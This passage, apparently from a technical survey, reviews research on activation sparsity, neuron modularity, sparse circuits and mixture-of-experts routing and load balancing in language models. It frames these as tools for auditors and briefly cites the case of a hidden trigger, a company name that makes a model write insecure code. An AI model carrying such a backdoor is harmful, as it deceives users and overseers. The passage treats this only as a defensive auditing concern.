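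Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, measured this by keeping the largest activations on each token until they make up a fraction $p$ of the total absolute value, and setting the rest to zero. If five neurons have the values 5, 3, 1, 0.5 and 0.5 and $p$ is 0.8, the first two stay and the sparsity $S_p$ is 60 percent. The critical sparsity is the highest level at which the model keeps 99 percent of its accuracy:

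$$S_{\text{crit}} = \max \{\, S_p : \text{accuracy}_p \ge 0.99 \times \text{accuracy}_{\text{original}} \,\}$$

Critical sparsity tended to rise with model size in the Gemma 3, Llama and Qwen2.5 families, but it also depended on other factors and varied considerably between tasks. The levels were far below those of T5. A diffusion language model with the architecture of Llama 3 8B averaged about 68 percent, and the ordinary Llama models were substantially lower. The ordinary Llama models therefore need more than a third of their neurons on a typical task under this simple rule. Szatkowski and colleagues regard their figures as a lower bound on sparsity, since a rule tuned to each layer might remove more.

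They also measured a mixture-of-experts model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, and found that its experts tolerate at least as much sparsity as dense models do. So even in the experts that run for a token, many neurons hardly matter, and the routing doesn't show which ones.

A sample of text can't show how neurons behave on text outside it. Ren and Liu (2025), in *Revisiting Transformers through the Lens of Low Entropy and Dynamic Sparsity*, avoided this problem by training small ReLU transformers on strings of five characters from a five-letter alphabet. There are only 3,125 such strings, so they ran all of them. In the narrowest model, over 40 percent of neurons fired on an average input, against about 15 percent in a model eight times as wide. The sparsity grew in jumps that coincided with spikes in the training loss. It did not develop when they used gradient descent with momentum instead of Adam, the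 usual optimiser, which again suggests that the training procedure produces it. Percentages from models this small are a poor guide to those in large ones, but the results show that the trend with size can hold over every possible input.

### Whether neurons form groups

If neurons came in stable groups with one function each, an auditor could inspect groups instead of single neurons. In *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2023) looked for such groups in T5. They used correlations between neurons to divide each feed-forward layer into 16 groups without changing any weights.

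They then tested 576 narrow abilities, such as distinguishing two senses of a word, recognising a true statement about the world, or judging the sentiment of a review. For each ability, they marked the 1 percent of neurons in a layer whose activations best predicted the right answer. They counted a group as functional if it held more marked neurons than expected by chance, at a significance level of 0.001.

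| How the neurons were grouped | Functional for word senses | Functional for facts | Functional for tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| By correlation | 33.8% | 21.4% | 12.0% |
| At random | 25.2% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

A quarter of the random control groups passed the test for word senses, because the same neurons predict many word senses and any group containing them passes. Most of the apparent grouping for word senses is thus an artefact of the test. The difference between correlation-based and random groups is much larger for facts and tasks, which is better evidence that the correlation-based groups reflect something in the model.

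Zhang and colleagues also added noise to the groups, after dividing the layers more finely, into 96. Disturbing a tenth of the groups in the last four layers, about 3 percent of all groups, lowered accuracy by nearly 30 percent, to chance level. Above 6 percent, disturbing whole groups did more damage than disturbing the same number of individually chosen neurons. But they had picked groups that were useful for four datasets combined, and the damage extended to five other datasets. The experiment shows that these groups matter, but not that anyone could remove one ability and keep the rest, which editing requires.

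The grouping method worked only on ReLU models. In *Unlocking Emergent Modularity in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Huang and Fu (2023) fine-tuned dense models as mixture-of-experts models built from their existing neurons, including models as large as Llama-30B, which uses the Swish activation function. This suggests the groups are usable, but not that each has a function a person could name. *Configurable Foundation Models* (2024) compared the top 5 percent of neurons for each of seven capabilities and found largely different sets, although the sets for translation and linguistic ability overlapped more than expected by chance.

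The most thorough later test covers six dense models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, gave them 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. Each problem had a twin with a different answer, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. They scored each neuron $i$ by

$$a_i = (h_i - h_i')\, \frac{\partial m}{\partial h_i}$$

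where $h_i$ and $h_i'$ are its activations on the two versions and $m$ is the model's preference for the right answer over the twin's answer. The score estimates how much $m$ would change if the neuron took its value from the other version. This technique is called attribution patching, and it scores all neurons at once.

The top 0.1 percent of neurons for two tasks overlapped by 12.9 percent on average when the tasks were in the same domain and by 3.0 percent when they were in different domains. Han and colleagues then set one task's top neurons to the values they took on the twin problem and tested the model on another task. Accuracy fell by 25.9 percent if both tasks were in the same domain and by 2.5 percent if they were not. Language neurons were the most selective. Changing them lowered accuracy by 20.4 percent on other language tasks and by less than 0.5 percent on tasks in other domains.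 Social reasoning neurons were less selective, with drops of 7.9 percent within the domain and 2.0 percent outside it.

Shared vocabulary alone probably doesn't explain this, although social problems mention people and physical ones mention objects. Han and colleagues ran the same analysis on GPT-2, an older model that represents such words but can't solve the reasoning problems. In GPT-2, language was separate from everything else, but the three kinds of reasoning were not separate from one another.

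The scoring method is still biased towards finding separate modules. A neuron with the same activation on both versions scores zero, even if the model needs it for both, so neurons that support every task tend to drop out before the comparison. The remaining overlap across domains is small but far above chance, since two random sets of 0.1 percent of neurons would overlap by about 0.1 percent or less. *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026) reports a small set of neurons that stay highly active across many different tasks, which also counts against a clean division. The domains are also broad, so knowing which neurons serve formal reasoning would do little to help an auditor find a company name that triggers insecure code.

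The modules may also be sets of directions in activation space rather than sets of neurons. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) tested for this kind of separation. In language models, removing one set of directions affected syntax and removing another affected semantics, although both sets used overlapping neurons. This fits with superposition. If the result holds generally, a list of neurons is the wrong way to describe a module, and editing a model by switching neurons off will do more damage than necessary.

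### About 200 neurons for subject-verb agreement

The case for implicit sparse circuits is much stronger when an experiment starts from one behaviour and removes everything else. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this for subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. After "The athlete that the managers like", the model should score "does" higher than "do". Their measure $m$ is the score of the correct verb form minus the score of the wrong one.

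They ranked neurons on 300 pairs of sentences, kept the highest-ranked ones as the circuit $C$, and set all other neurons to their average activation. Setting neurons to an average is called mean ablation. They evaluated the circuit on 40 held-out pairs with two quantities:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{m(\overline{C}) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

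Here $m(M)$ is the result for the whole model, and $m(\varnothing)$ is the result with every neuron set to its average. $m(C)$ is the result when only the circuit runs normally, and $m(\overline{C})$ is the result when everything except the circuit does. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0.

Suppose the correct verb scores 5.0 points above the incorrect one in the whole model and 1.0 point above it in the fully averaged model. If the margin is 4.6 with the circuit alone, the circuit's faithfulness is 3.6/4.0 = 0.9. If the margin is 1.4 without the circuit, completeness is 0.1, and little of the behaviour remains. If completeness were 0.6, an editor who removed only the circuit would leave most of the behaviour in place, because other neurons can also produce it.

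Earlier studies mostly concluded that neurons make poor units for circuits. Arora and colleagues attribute this to those studies having measured the layer's output, after the matrix $W_{\text{down}}$, instead of the neurons themselves, which are the entries of $h$ before it. $W_{\text{down}}$ spreads each neuron over the whole output vector, so describing one neuron's effect can take thousands of output coordinates. Circuits built from the entries of $h$ were about 100 times smaller than those built from output coordinates. This is probably because the activation function acts on each neuron separately, which favors features that line up with neurons during training, and nothing similar lines them up with output coordinates.

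A better ranking method further reduced the number of neurons needed. The usual method, integrated gradients, moves each activation gradually from one sentence's value to the other's and averages the gradient along the way, which took ten backward passes through the network. Arora and colleagues used RelP, which needs one. RelP fixes the attention weights, the normalisation factors and the curved part of Swish at their values for the current input, which simplifies the network enough for one gradient calculation to divide the model's score among the neurons. With RelP, about 200 of Llama 3.1 8B's 458,752 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, similar to the number of features needed with sparse autoencoders. Two sizes of Gemma 2 gave similar results.

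The experiment isolates the choice between singular and plural. The 200 neurons don't do everything else needed to produce "does". The measure compares two forms of the same verb, so anything that raises both scores equally doesn't affect it. Mean ablation also leaves each removed neuron's average contribution in place. The computation that recognises that a verb comes next and the attention that carries information from "athlete" to the end of the phrase can therefore both stay outside the circuit.

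Another kind of ablation sets neurons to zero, which removes their average contribution as well but can put the network into a state that never occurs in normal use. When Arora and colleagues repeated one version of the experiment this way, neurons before $W_{\text{down}}$ again gave the smallest circuits. This supports the comparison between methods more than it supports the figure of 200, which was measured on one task with one way of removing neurons.

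The connections are also much less sparse than the neurons. A circuit built from the top 1,000 neurons needed about 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness of just over 80 percent. That is too many to read in a diagram, although a person could inspect 200 neurons one at a time.

### Reading a circuit through a replacement model

Anthropic's researchers took another route in 2025. They trained a replacement for the feed-forward layers, called a cross-layer transcoder, which imitates the layers' outputs with features of which only a few are active at a time. For a given prompt they drew an attribution graph, with the active features as nodes and their influence on each other as arrows. The features are easier to label than neurons usually are, but the imitation is imperfect. For a single layer, the relation is

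$$\text{FFN}(x) = \widehat{\text{FFN}}(x) + e(x)$$

where $\widehat{\text{FFN}}$ is the trained replacement and $e(x)$ is the error term, the part of the output that the replacement got wrong. Adding $e(x)$ back makes the output exact for that prompt, but the error is an unlabelled vector, and a path that runs into it can't be followed any further. The more an answer depends on error terms, the less the graph explains. This is a particular concern in an audit, since a transcoder may imitate rare behaviours badly if its training text contained few examples of them.

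Neurons leave no such remainder, because their contributions add up exactly to the layer's output. Arora and colleagues give this as a main reason to prefer neurons. In their comparison, a sparse autoencoder circuit could include the error term as one of its parts. RelP also uses what they call a replacement model, but this is the original model with some quantities held fixed, and they use it only to rank neurons. They test the resulting circuits in the unaltered model.

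One of Anthropic's examples asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The attribution graph showed intermediate steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. Arora and colleagues looked for the same steps in the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They used RelP to identify 257 neurons with a substantial influence on the answer. They then selected 23 of these by hand, using automatically generated descriptions, and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

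Each group of neurons was tested by multiplying its activations by a constant between −4 and 4. Steering five of the six groups changed the model's top answer in ways that fitted their labels, while steering the "state" group did not change it. Suppressing the "Texas" neurons, for example, made the model name the capitals of other states. On most of a set of 50 such questions, adjusting a single "say a capital" neuron made the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

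The same steps appeared in two models studied with different methods, so they are unlikely to be an artifact of either method. But the hand selection makes the circuit look tidier than it is. The researchers left out 234 of the 257 neurons, knew from Anthropic's work which groups to look for, and chose the steering strength for each group. An auditor who didn't know the steps in advance would have to examine all 257 neurons for a single prompt.

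A third option is to rewrite the weights so that they have fewer connections. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, approximate a weight matrix by the product of two sparse ones:

$$W \approx AB = \sum_i A_{:,i}\, B_{i,:}$$

Each term in the sum is a unit that reads from a few inputs through a column of $A$ and writes to a few outputs through a row of $B$. Investigators can switch these units off one at a time, as they can with neurons. Fitting the two matrices took less than 1 percent of the data needed to train a transcoder of the same accuracy, and the resulting circuits had fewer connections on tasks such as identifying which person a sentence refers to.

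Yan and colleagues also tried two exact factorisations with dense matrices. Both needed more connections for the same effect, so factoring the matrix was not enough alone to produce this result. They warn that the choice of ablation can change conclusions about circuits, so they repeated their GPT-2 comparison with zeros instead of averages. The sparse factors still needed the fewest connections.

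The method has its own replacement error, however. For Qwen3.5-27B, the largest model in the study, Yan and colleagues replaced one matrix. When they replaced all 48 attention and feed-forward matrices in GPT-2 Small, the errors accumulated and the loss reached 3.90. Fine-tuning the nonzero weights lowered it to 3.44, about the same as the loss of a model trained with sparse weights from the start on roughly 140 times as many tokens. But the resulting circuits describe the fine-tuned copy, and the study measures how well they work against that copy. Anyone auditing the original model would still have to check that it works the same way.

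### Searching without choosing a task first

To find the circuits for agreement and for state capitals, researchers first chose a task, usually a simple one with a single correct next word. Finding a small circuit for one task doesn't show that the model divides into parts. Another task may use entirely different neurons, or many of the same ones for another purpose.

In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026), Shilov, Fel and colleagues therefore started from text instead of tasks. They ran Llama 3.1 8B on ten million prompts and recorded the five most influential neurons in each of the first 30 layers. They linked neurons that appeared together more often than their individual frequencies would predict, then used a clustering algorithm to divide the resulting network into groups they call communities.

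They tested these groups on another ten million prompts with the KL divergence, a measure that is zero when two sets of next-token probabilities agree and grows as they differ. A group explains its layers' contribution to a prediction if three conditions hold:

- Removing the group changes the prediction substantially, with a divergence of at least 0.7.
- Removing all other neurons in those layers, except a few that are almost always influential, changes it little, with a divergence of at most 0.2.
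- Removing the group along with those other neurons changes the prediction substantially, which rules out layers that weren't contributing anyway.

One group, six of the 86,016 neurons in six layers, makes the model choose a word that starts with a vowel after "an". On prompts ending in "an", removing the six gave a median divergence of 4.99, while keeping only these six and four of the neurons that are almost always influential gave 0.053. Other groups close brackets, copy a file name from earlier in the text, or add numbers. Because each group works on many prompts, these groups are better candidates for reusable parts than a circuit found on one template.

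On 10.3 percent of the prompts, Shilov and colleagues found a group that explained at least one layer's contribution, against 3 percent for a random baseline. They found a group that explained at least 12 layers at once on 3.3 percent. Even on these prompts, the group explains only part of the model's computation, because all other layers run normally. A language model labeled 42.3 percent of the classified groups as completing common phrases, and only 3.7 percent as retrieving information or computing something.

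The other 90 percent of prompts may still use sparse circuits that the method can't find. It examines only the last token of each prompt, so it misses circuits that spread over several positions. Each run of the clustering algorithm also puts a neuron in just one group, although we would expect neurons to have several roles under superposition. The method links two neurons only if they appear together on at least five prompts, which is a more serious limitation for an audit. A circuit that responds to one company's name could easily fall below that threshold in a sample of ordinary text, and the auditor wouldn't know it was missing.

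The groups also differ in how much removing one neuron affects them. Shilov and colleagues tested the "an" group with the rest of its layers switched off. Removing any one of its six neurons made almost no difference, because the others compensated. In the group that copies names from earlier text, removing one neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. An investigator who tested neurons one at a time would find the copying neuron but wrongly conclude that none of the six "an" neurons mattered.

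## Training experiments: computation saved and routing collapse

A sparse circuit in a dense model saves no computation by itself, because the model still computes every neuron. An MoE model saves computation by skipping most of its experts, which is why developers accept the difficulty of training a router and why so many of the leading open models have one. The rules that keep a router stable also matter for interpreting the model, because they affect how much the router's choices reveal about the text.

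### What an MoE model saves

*OLMoE* directly compares a dense model with 1.3 billion parameters and an MoE model with OLMoE's layout and the same number of active parameters, each trained on 130 billion tokens. Both models used 8,192 neurons per layer for each token. The MoE model reached the dense model's final quality with about a third of the tokens. But its extra parameters took up memory and slowed training to 23,600 tokens per second on each GPU, compared with 37,500 for the dense model, so it still needed about half the training time.

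This comparison gives the two models equal computation per token and lets the MoE model store five times as many parameters. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (Ternovtsii and Bilak, 2026) compares small models both at equal computation and at equal total parameters, using perplexity ($e$ raised to the average loss per token; lower is better). Its MoE model had 85 million parameters and ran 12 neurons per layer. It averaged 34.2 over three runs, slightly better than the 34.5 of a dense model with 12 neurons per layer. A dense model with the same total number of parameters as the MoE model reached 29.4, but it did about 93 times as much feed-forward computation on each token. No developer would build a dense model with 12 neurons per layer, so the small gain at equal computation is weak evidence about large models. The MoE model's worse result at equal total parameters agrees with the toy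 models of Chaudhari and colleagues, where dense models also did better.

Developers can choose how many parameters to store for each one they use. Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026), in *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, looked for the best ratio by training MoE models with 104 million to 2.7 billion active parameters and up to 79 billion in total. They fitted this formula to the training loss:

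$$L = a\,P_{\text{total}}^{-\alpha} + b\,D^{-\beta} + c\,q^{-\lambda} + j\,q^{-\delta}\,G^{-\eta}\,P_{\text{total}}^{-\gamma} + e$$

$P_{\text{total}}$ is the total number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training tokens, and $q$ is the share of parameters the model uses for each token. $G$ is how many times narrower an expert is than the dense layer it replaces. The other letters are fitted constants. Storing more parameters lowers the first term, while using a smaller share of them raises the third and fourth.

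Training takes about $6 P_{\text{active}} D$ arithmetic operations, an estimate that doesn't count unused parameters. For a model with 1 billion active parameters, 100 billion training tokens and $G = 4$, going from 5 billion to 20 billion total parameters lowers the first term by 0.11 and raises the two sparsity terms by a total of 0.05, according to the fitted constants. The predicted loss therefore falls by 0.06 for the same arithmetic. Across the range that Sarkar and colleagues tested, the sparsest model always had the lowest predicted loss.

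A best ratio appeared only when the analysis included the limits of real machines. Very sparse models spend more time moving data between chips, so they complete less training in a given time. On four servers running for five days, models that left more than 96 percent of their parameters unused could not complete the training that the formula called for. The best model for that budget was less sparse than the formula's extreme, and its predicted loss was 0.031 lower. The largest open models are similarly sparse, although their developers have far more hardware. Kimi K3.1 Pro leaves about 96 percent of its parameters unused on each token, and Amazon's Ergo leaves 95 percent.

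Smaller experts also improve performance, up to a point. The OLMoE team kept the parameter counts fixed and went from 8 experts with one active to 32 experts with four active, which improved two benchmark scores by around 10 percent. Moving to 64 experts with eight active added only 1 to 2 percent. In Sarkar and colleagues' runs, the loss stopped improving once experts were about a quarter as wide as the dense layer. Smaller experts should be easier to label, but training efficiency gives developers little reason to shrink them to the size of a few neurons.

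### Turning a dense model into experts

Most neurons in a ReLU model output zero on any given token, so researchers have tried to skip them in models that are already trained. MoEfication, a 2022 method, divides each feed-forward layer into groups of neurons with similar weights, treats the groups as experts, and trains a small router to predict which groups will be active. It leaves the parameters unchanged and saves computation by running only the selected groups.

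*Exploiting Activation Sparsity with Dense to Dynamic-k Mixture-of-Experts Conversion* (Szatkowski, Wójcik and colleagues, 2023) found several weaknesses in this method. It always runs the same number of experts, although the number of active neurons varies widely from token to token. Its routers also predict each expert's contribution poorly, and they depend on ReLU's exact zeros. Szatkowski and colleagues instead trained the router to predict the length of each expert's output vector, and ran every expert whose prediction was at least $\tau$ times the largest. When $\tau$ is 0.5, two experts run if the predictions are 10, 6, 1 and 0.5, but only one runs if they are 10, 1, 1 and 0.5.

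Before the conversion, they fine-tuned the model with a penalty on the number of active neurons:

$$\frac{\left(\sum_i |a_i|\right)^2}{\sum_i a_i^2}$$

If $m$ neurons have equal nonzero activations and the rest are zero, this expression equals $m$, so lowering it concentrates the layer's activity in fewer neurons. With 70 percent of the original computation, a converted Gemma-2B model kept 98.7 percent of its accuracy on yes-or-no questions, compared with 92.2 percent for MoEfication. With 10 percent of the computation, it kept 90.9 percent. The original accuracy was 68.4 percent, so at that level the converted model got about 62 percent of the questions right, which is what a model would score on this benchmark by always answering yes.

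The conversion can also happen during training. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Benefit of Activation Sparsity in Pre-training*, switched small models back and forth between dense and MoE training. Dense training alone took up to 1.44 times as much computation to reach comparable quality. After training, the feed-forward layers of the switched models could also run up to twice as fast.

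They also found that the share of inactive neurons settled at about 90 percent after 20,000 training steps, but which neurons fired together kept changing. Late in training, the groups were similar between consecutive checkpoints but not between distant ones. A map made by grouping a dense model's neurons can therefore go out of date if a developer continues training the model, even when the overall sparsity stays the same. The models had only about 100 million parameters, so large models may not drift at the same rate.

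Another kind of conversion, called upcycling, copies the whole feed-forward layer into every expert and continues training so that the copies can diverge. The OLMoE team upcycled a dense model that had already trained on 2 trillion tokens. An MoE model trained from scratch caught up with it after about 500 billion tokens, only a quarter of the number used to train the dense model, so the team trained OLMoE from scratch.

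### Spark Transformer

In *Spark Transformer*, You, Wu and colleagues (2025) built neuron-level sparsity into a model from the start. They trained a version of Google's Gemma 2 2B with the same data and parameter count, but with only 8 percent of the neurons in each feed-forward layer active for each token. Its benchmark scores were close to the original's.

The difficulty is finding the active neurons without computing all of them. Spark Transformer gives part of the input vector to a predictor. If the input has $d$ entries, the layer uses the first $r$ of them to compute a rough score for each of its $n$ neurons. It keeps the $k$ neurons with the highest scores and uses the remaining $d - r$ entries only for those. The number of arithmetic operations per token is

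$$\text{standard layer: } 4dn, \qquad \text{Spark layer: } 2rn + 2(d-r)k + 2dk$$

With the model's dimensions, $d = 2{,}304$, $n = 13{,}824$, $r = 1{,}024$ and $k = 1{,}106$, a standard layer takes 127 million operations and a Spark layer takes 36 million. Of those 36 million, 8 million go to the active neurons and 28 million to scoring neurons, most of which the layer then discards. A conventional router needs much less computation. OLMoE's router computes 64 scores per layer, and the eight selected experts have 8,192 neurons with three weight vectors each. Routing therefore adds about 0.3 percent to the work of the experts.

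Even picking the top scores can slow training, and one existing routine made it more than ten times slower. You et al. instead calculated the mean and standard deviation of the scores and kept those more than about 1.4 standard deviations above the mean. If the scores follow a bell curve, this keeps 8 percent of them. The scores followed one closely enough that the share stayed near 8 percent throughout training.

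Spark Transformer also limits attention to 256 earlier tokens, and in total needs 2.5 times fewer operations per token than Gemma 2. The gain in speed was smaller. When generating one text at a time, the model was 1.35 to 1.79 times faster on a 16-core processor and 1.25 to 1.40 times faster on an Nvidia T4, a low-end GPU. *Model Casting and Low-Parameter Gating* (2026) reports larger gains for a 5.8-billion-parameter model. With 90 percent of neurons inactive, its feed-forward layers ran 2.1 to 3.3 times faster on a GPU, depending on the method used to select neurons. This is still far below the tenfold speedup that the share of inactive neurons might suggest.

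"Spark Transformer" (You et al.) describes its design as a mixture of "minimum" experts, in which each neuron is an expert with its own small router. This could help interpretability because, unlike a standard dense model, a Spark model selects about 1,100 neurons in each of its 26 layers for each token and sets the rest to exactly zero. An investigator can therefore rule out 92 percent of the neurons on that token without an ablation. That still leaves about 29,000 neurons, far more than the 200 or so that Arora and colleagues needed for subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B.

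### Why hardware favours blocks

GPUs are fast because they do the same operation on many numbers at once and read neighbouring numbers from memory together. Scattered zeros disrupt both. *Event-Driven Language Models with Sparse Neural Activity for Neuromorphic Hardware* (2026) explains that GPU threads run in lockstep, so a thread that skips a zero often waits for the others. The program also has to look up where the nonzero values are and then read weights from scattered places in memory.

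Processing many tokens at once makes sparsity even harder to exploit, because different tokens use different neurons. If 64 tokens each used a random 8 percent of the neurons, only about 0.5 percent would go unused, so the GPU would have to load nearly every weight. Real tokens share more neurons than that, and Spark Transformer still processed prompts 1.86 times faster on a CPU in chunks of 64 tokens.

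With experts, the program can first sort the tokens by expert. If 64 tokens each use 8 of 64 experts, each expert receives eight tokens on average and processes them in one dense matrix multiplication. Most of the experts' weights still have to be loaded, but the arithmetic is regular. Because training always involves large batches, Zhang and colleagues chose groups of neurons over single neurons for this regularity.

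Better software is narrowing the gap. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) presents GPU programs that exploit scattered zeros in large batches to speed up both training and inference. But for now, an expert's boundaries mostly reflect what runs efficiently on the hardware. The developer sets the number and width of the experts before training, and this choice does not make each expert correspond to one subject.

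### How routing collapses

Skipping experts creates a problem that dense training doesn't have. All experts start with random weights and are equally useless. Suppose the router happens to give expert 6 a high score on most tokens. Only the selected experts contribute to the output, so only they receive a gradient, the signal that training uses to adjust weights. After some training, expert 6 gives useful outputs, while the rarely selected experts still give random ones. Putting more weight on expert 6 now lowers the loss, so training raises its score. Expert 6 then receives more tokens and improves further.

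OLMoE reports routing collapse in a test run without load balancing. In the first layer, the router initially sent every token to the sixth expert, then began sending some to the first expert. The other experts took up memory but did almost nothing. Within a few billion tokens, this model had a higher loss than one trained with balancing.

Why doesn't the router correct itself when a neglected expert would be better? Xu, Deng and Zeng (2026), in *Softmax Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, analysed how quickly its probability can recover. For two experts, let $x$ be the router's probability for the neglected one, and let $\Delta$ measure how much the loss would fall if weight moved to it. Their equations then reduce to

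$$\frac{dx}{dt} = 2x^2(1-x)^2\Delta$$

The squares appear because the slope of the softmax enters twice, first when the gradient passes back from the probabilities to the scores, and again when the changed scores become new probabilities. The probability grows at a rate of $0.125\Delta$ at $x = 0.5$ but only about $0.0002\Delta$ at $x = 0.01$, which is about 640 times slower for the same advantage. An expert that starts at 0.001 needs about ten times as long to recover as one that starts at 0.01.

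Xu and colleagues also proved that collapse is temporary in a simplified model where the experts keep learning towards one common target. Every expert ends up with a routing probability above zero, but if the experts learn slowly, the router can stay concentrated for a long time first. The proof assumes that every expert contributes at least a little to the output, but standard MoE layers use only the top few experts for each token, so the others get no gradient from that token. In experiments with small transformers, suppressed experts recovered partly because gradients from one class of tokens favoured them more than gradients from other tokens did. When Xu and colleagues removed this difference, recovery took longer.

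A collapsed layer would be easy to audit in one respect, since there would be only one or two experts to examine. But its routing record would be nearly the same for every text, so it wouldn't help anyone locate a behaviour.

### The balancing loss

The usual remedy adds a term to the training loss:

$$L_{\text{balance}} = \alpha N \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i P_i$$

Here $N$ is the number of experts, $f_i$ is the fraction of tokens that the router sends to expert $i$, and $P_i$ is the average probability that it gives to this expert. The constant $\alpha$ sets the strength and is commonly 0.01.

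In a layer with four experts that runs one per token, a router that spreads tokens and probabilities evenly makes every $f_i$ and $P_i$ equal to 0.25. Leaving out $\alpha$, the load-balancing loss is then $4 \times 4 \times 0.25 \times 0.25 = 1$. If one expert receives every token with an average probability of 0.7, the loss is $4 \times 1 \times 0.7 = 2.8$, because the other three experts have an $f_i$ of zero and add nothing. With $\alpha = 0.01$, collapse increases the load-balancing loss by 0.018, which is small compared with a typical language-modelling loss of 2 or 3.

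The fractions $f_i$ come from counting, so they have no gradient. Training can only adjust the probabilities $P_i$, and the gradient for each $P_i$ is proportional to $f_i$. The most overused expert therefore loses probability fastest.

This loss prevents collapse but doesn't make the routing informative. Suppose a quarter of the text is code, a quarter law, a quarter fiction and a quarter chemistry. The sum is 1 whether the router confidently sends each subject to its own expert or sends tokens to experts at random. *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (2026) makes the general point that such losses depend only on totals over many tokens, so they contain no information about which expert would have predicted a particular token better.

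Balanced experts can also differ in how well they have learned. In *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training*, Teng, Li and Wen (2026) gave extra weight to the experts with the highest losses. In a model with 10.3 billion parameters, this raised the average score on seven benchmarks from 66.3 to 67.7 percent. When they deliberately sent tokens to lower-ranked experts, the damage was 4.3 percent smaller than with ordinary training.

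Balanced routing also does not prevent two experts from learning the same thing. In *Synergistic Intra- and Cross-Layer Regularization Losses for MoE Expert Specialization*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026) penalised experts for having similar neuron activations on the same token. This penalty and a second loss, which encouraged consistent paths from layer to layer, together lowered perplexity by up to 2.7 percent. Duplicated experts can make ablation results misleading, as the six "an" neurons in Llama 3.1 8B can, because switching off only one may change little.

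### Balancing without a loss term

The balancing loss pulls the router away from whatever choice would best predict the text. An alternative leaves the training loss alone and adds a bias $b_i$ to each expert's score when the router picks the top experts. After each batch, the training program counts the tokens $n_i$ that went to each expert and compares them with the average $\bar{n}$:

$$b_i \leftarrow b_i + u \, \text{sign}(\bar{n} - n_i)$$

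An overused expert's bias goes down by a small step $u$, and an underused expert's bias goes up by the same amount. As in Kimi K3's router, the bias usually affects which experts run but not how much weight each expert's output gets.

Suppose expert 1 scores 0.60 on a token, expert 2 scores 0.58, and $u$ is 0.001. If expert 1 is overused and expert 2 underused for eleven batches in a row, their adjusted scores become 0.589 and 0.591. The token then goes to expert 2, even though the text is the same and expert 1 still has the higher unadjusted score. In a finished model the biases are fixed, so anyone with the weights can subtract the biases and see which experts the router would have picked based on the token's content alone.

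Researchers disagree about how well the method works. In Teng and colleagues' experiments it did worse than the balancing loss, averaging 64.3 percent against 66.3 percent in the larger model. Sarkar and colleagues used it for all their runs, but they found they needed several changes to keep training stable, and they kept a balancing loss within each sequence. One reason for the disagreement may be how many tokens the program counts before it adjusts the biases.

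### Which tokens have to balance

The same question applies to the balancing loss, and the answer strongly affects specialization. Developers split training across many GPUs, each of which processes a small part of the batch, called a micro-batch. A micro-batch may contain only a few sequences, often from the same kind of source. Most training software used to compute the balancing loss separately on each micro-batch and average the results.

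Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025) showed in *Demons in the Detail* that balancing each micro-batch separately discourages experts from specialising. If a micro-batch contains only code and the router sends all of it to one of four experts with an average probability of 0.7, the loss is 2.8, the same as if the whole layer had collapsed. To lower the loss, the router has to spread code across all four experts. If the program instead counts the tokens sent to each expert over the whole batch, which also contains law, fiction and chemistry, the same specialised routing can have a loss close to 1. The GPUs only need to exchange their counts, one number per expert.

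They trained MoE models of three sizes both ways: 3.4 billion parameters (0.6 billion active), 15 billion (2.54 billion active) and 43 billion (6.6 billion active). The table gives scores on a general-knowledge test (MMLU) and a set of school mathematics problems (GSM8k), and the average perplexity on held-out text.

| Model | Training tokens | Sequences balanced together | MMLU | GSM8k | Perplexity |
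|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 billion | 120 billion | 4 | 41.6 | 13.6 | 8.167 |
| 3.4 billion | 120 billion | 512 | 43.5 | 15.3 | 8.038 |
| 15 billion | 400 billion | 16 | 60.0 | 48.1 | 5.778 |
| 15 billion | 400 billion | 512 | 60.8 | 54.3 | 5.603 |
| 43 billion | 120 billion | 8 | 55.0 | 42.1 | 5.862 |
| 43 billion | 120 billion | 128 | 57.3 | 46.3 | 5.779 |

Balancing over more sequences improved every score and made the experts more specialized by subject. With micro-batch balancing, the router used nearly the same experts for literature, code and mathematics, and no expert received more than 15 percent of any subject's tokens. When balancing covered the larger batch, many experts each received more than 20 percent of the mathematics tokens. Several kinds of Chinese text shared many of their most-used experts, and these hardly overlapped with the most-used experts for code.

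A larger batch contains both more tokens and more varied ones, so Qiu and colleagues tested which mattered. They computed the loss on a random sample of the whole batch that was the size of a micro-batch. The perplexity was 8.041, almost the same as with the whole batch, so the variety of the tokens made the difference. Weakening the micro-batch loss to as little as an eighth of its strength barely helped, and perplexity stayed above 8.15. The bias-based method also had a higher perplexity when tokens were counted within micro-batches (8.521) than when they were counted over the whole batch (8.080).

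Balancing over the whole batch also worked better the earlier it began. In runs of 100,000 steps, perplexity was 7.199 with whole-batch balancing from the start and 7.383 with micro-batch balancing throughout. Switching from micro-batch to whole-batch balancing after 10,000 steps gave 7.283, and switching halfway through gave 7.322. The router settles early, so a developer who wants specialised experts can't easily add them later in training.

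Balancing the largest model over more sequences slowed training by only 5.8 percent, mainly because some GPUs had more work than others at any given moment. Adding back a very weak micro-batch loss reduced the slowdown to 2.6 percent. According to Li, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B uses this kind of balancing over the whole batch.

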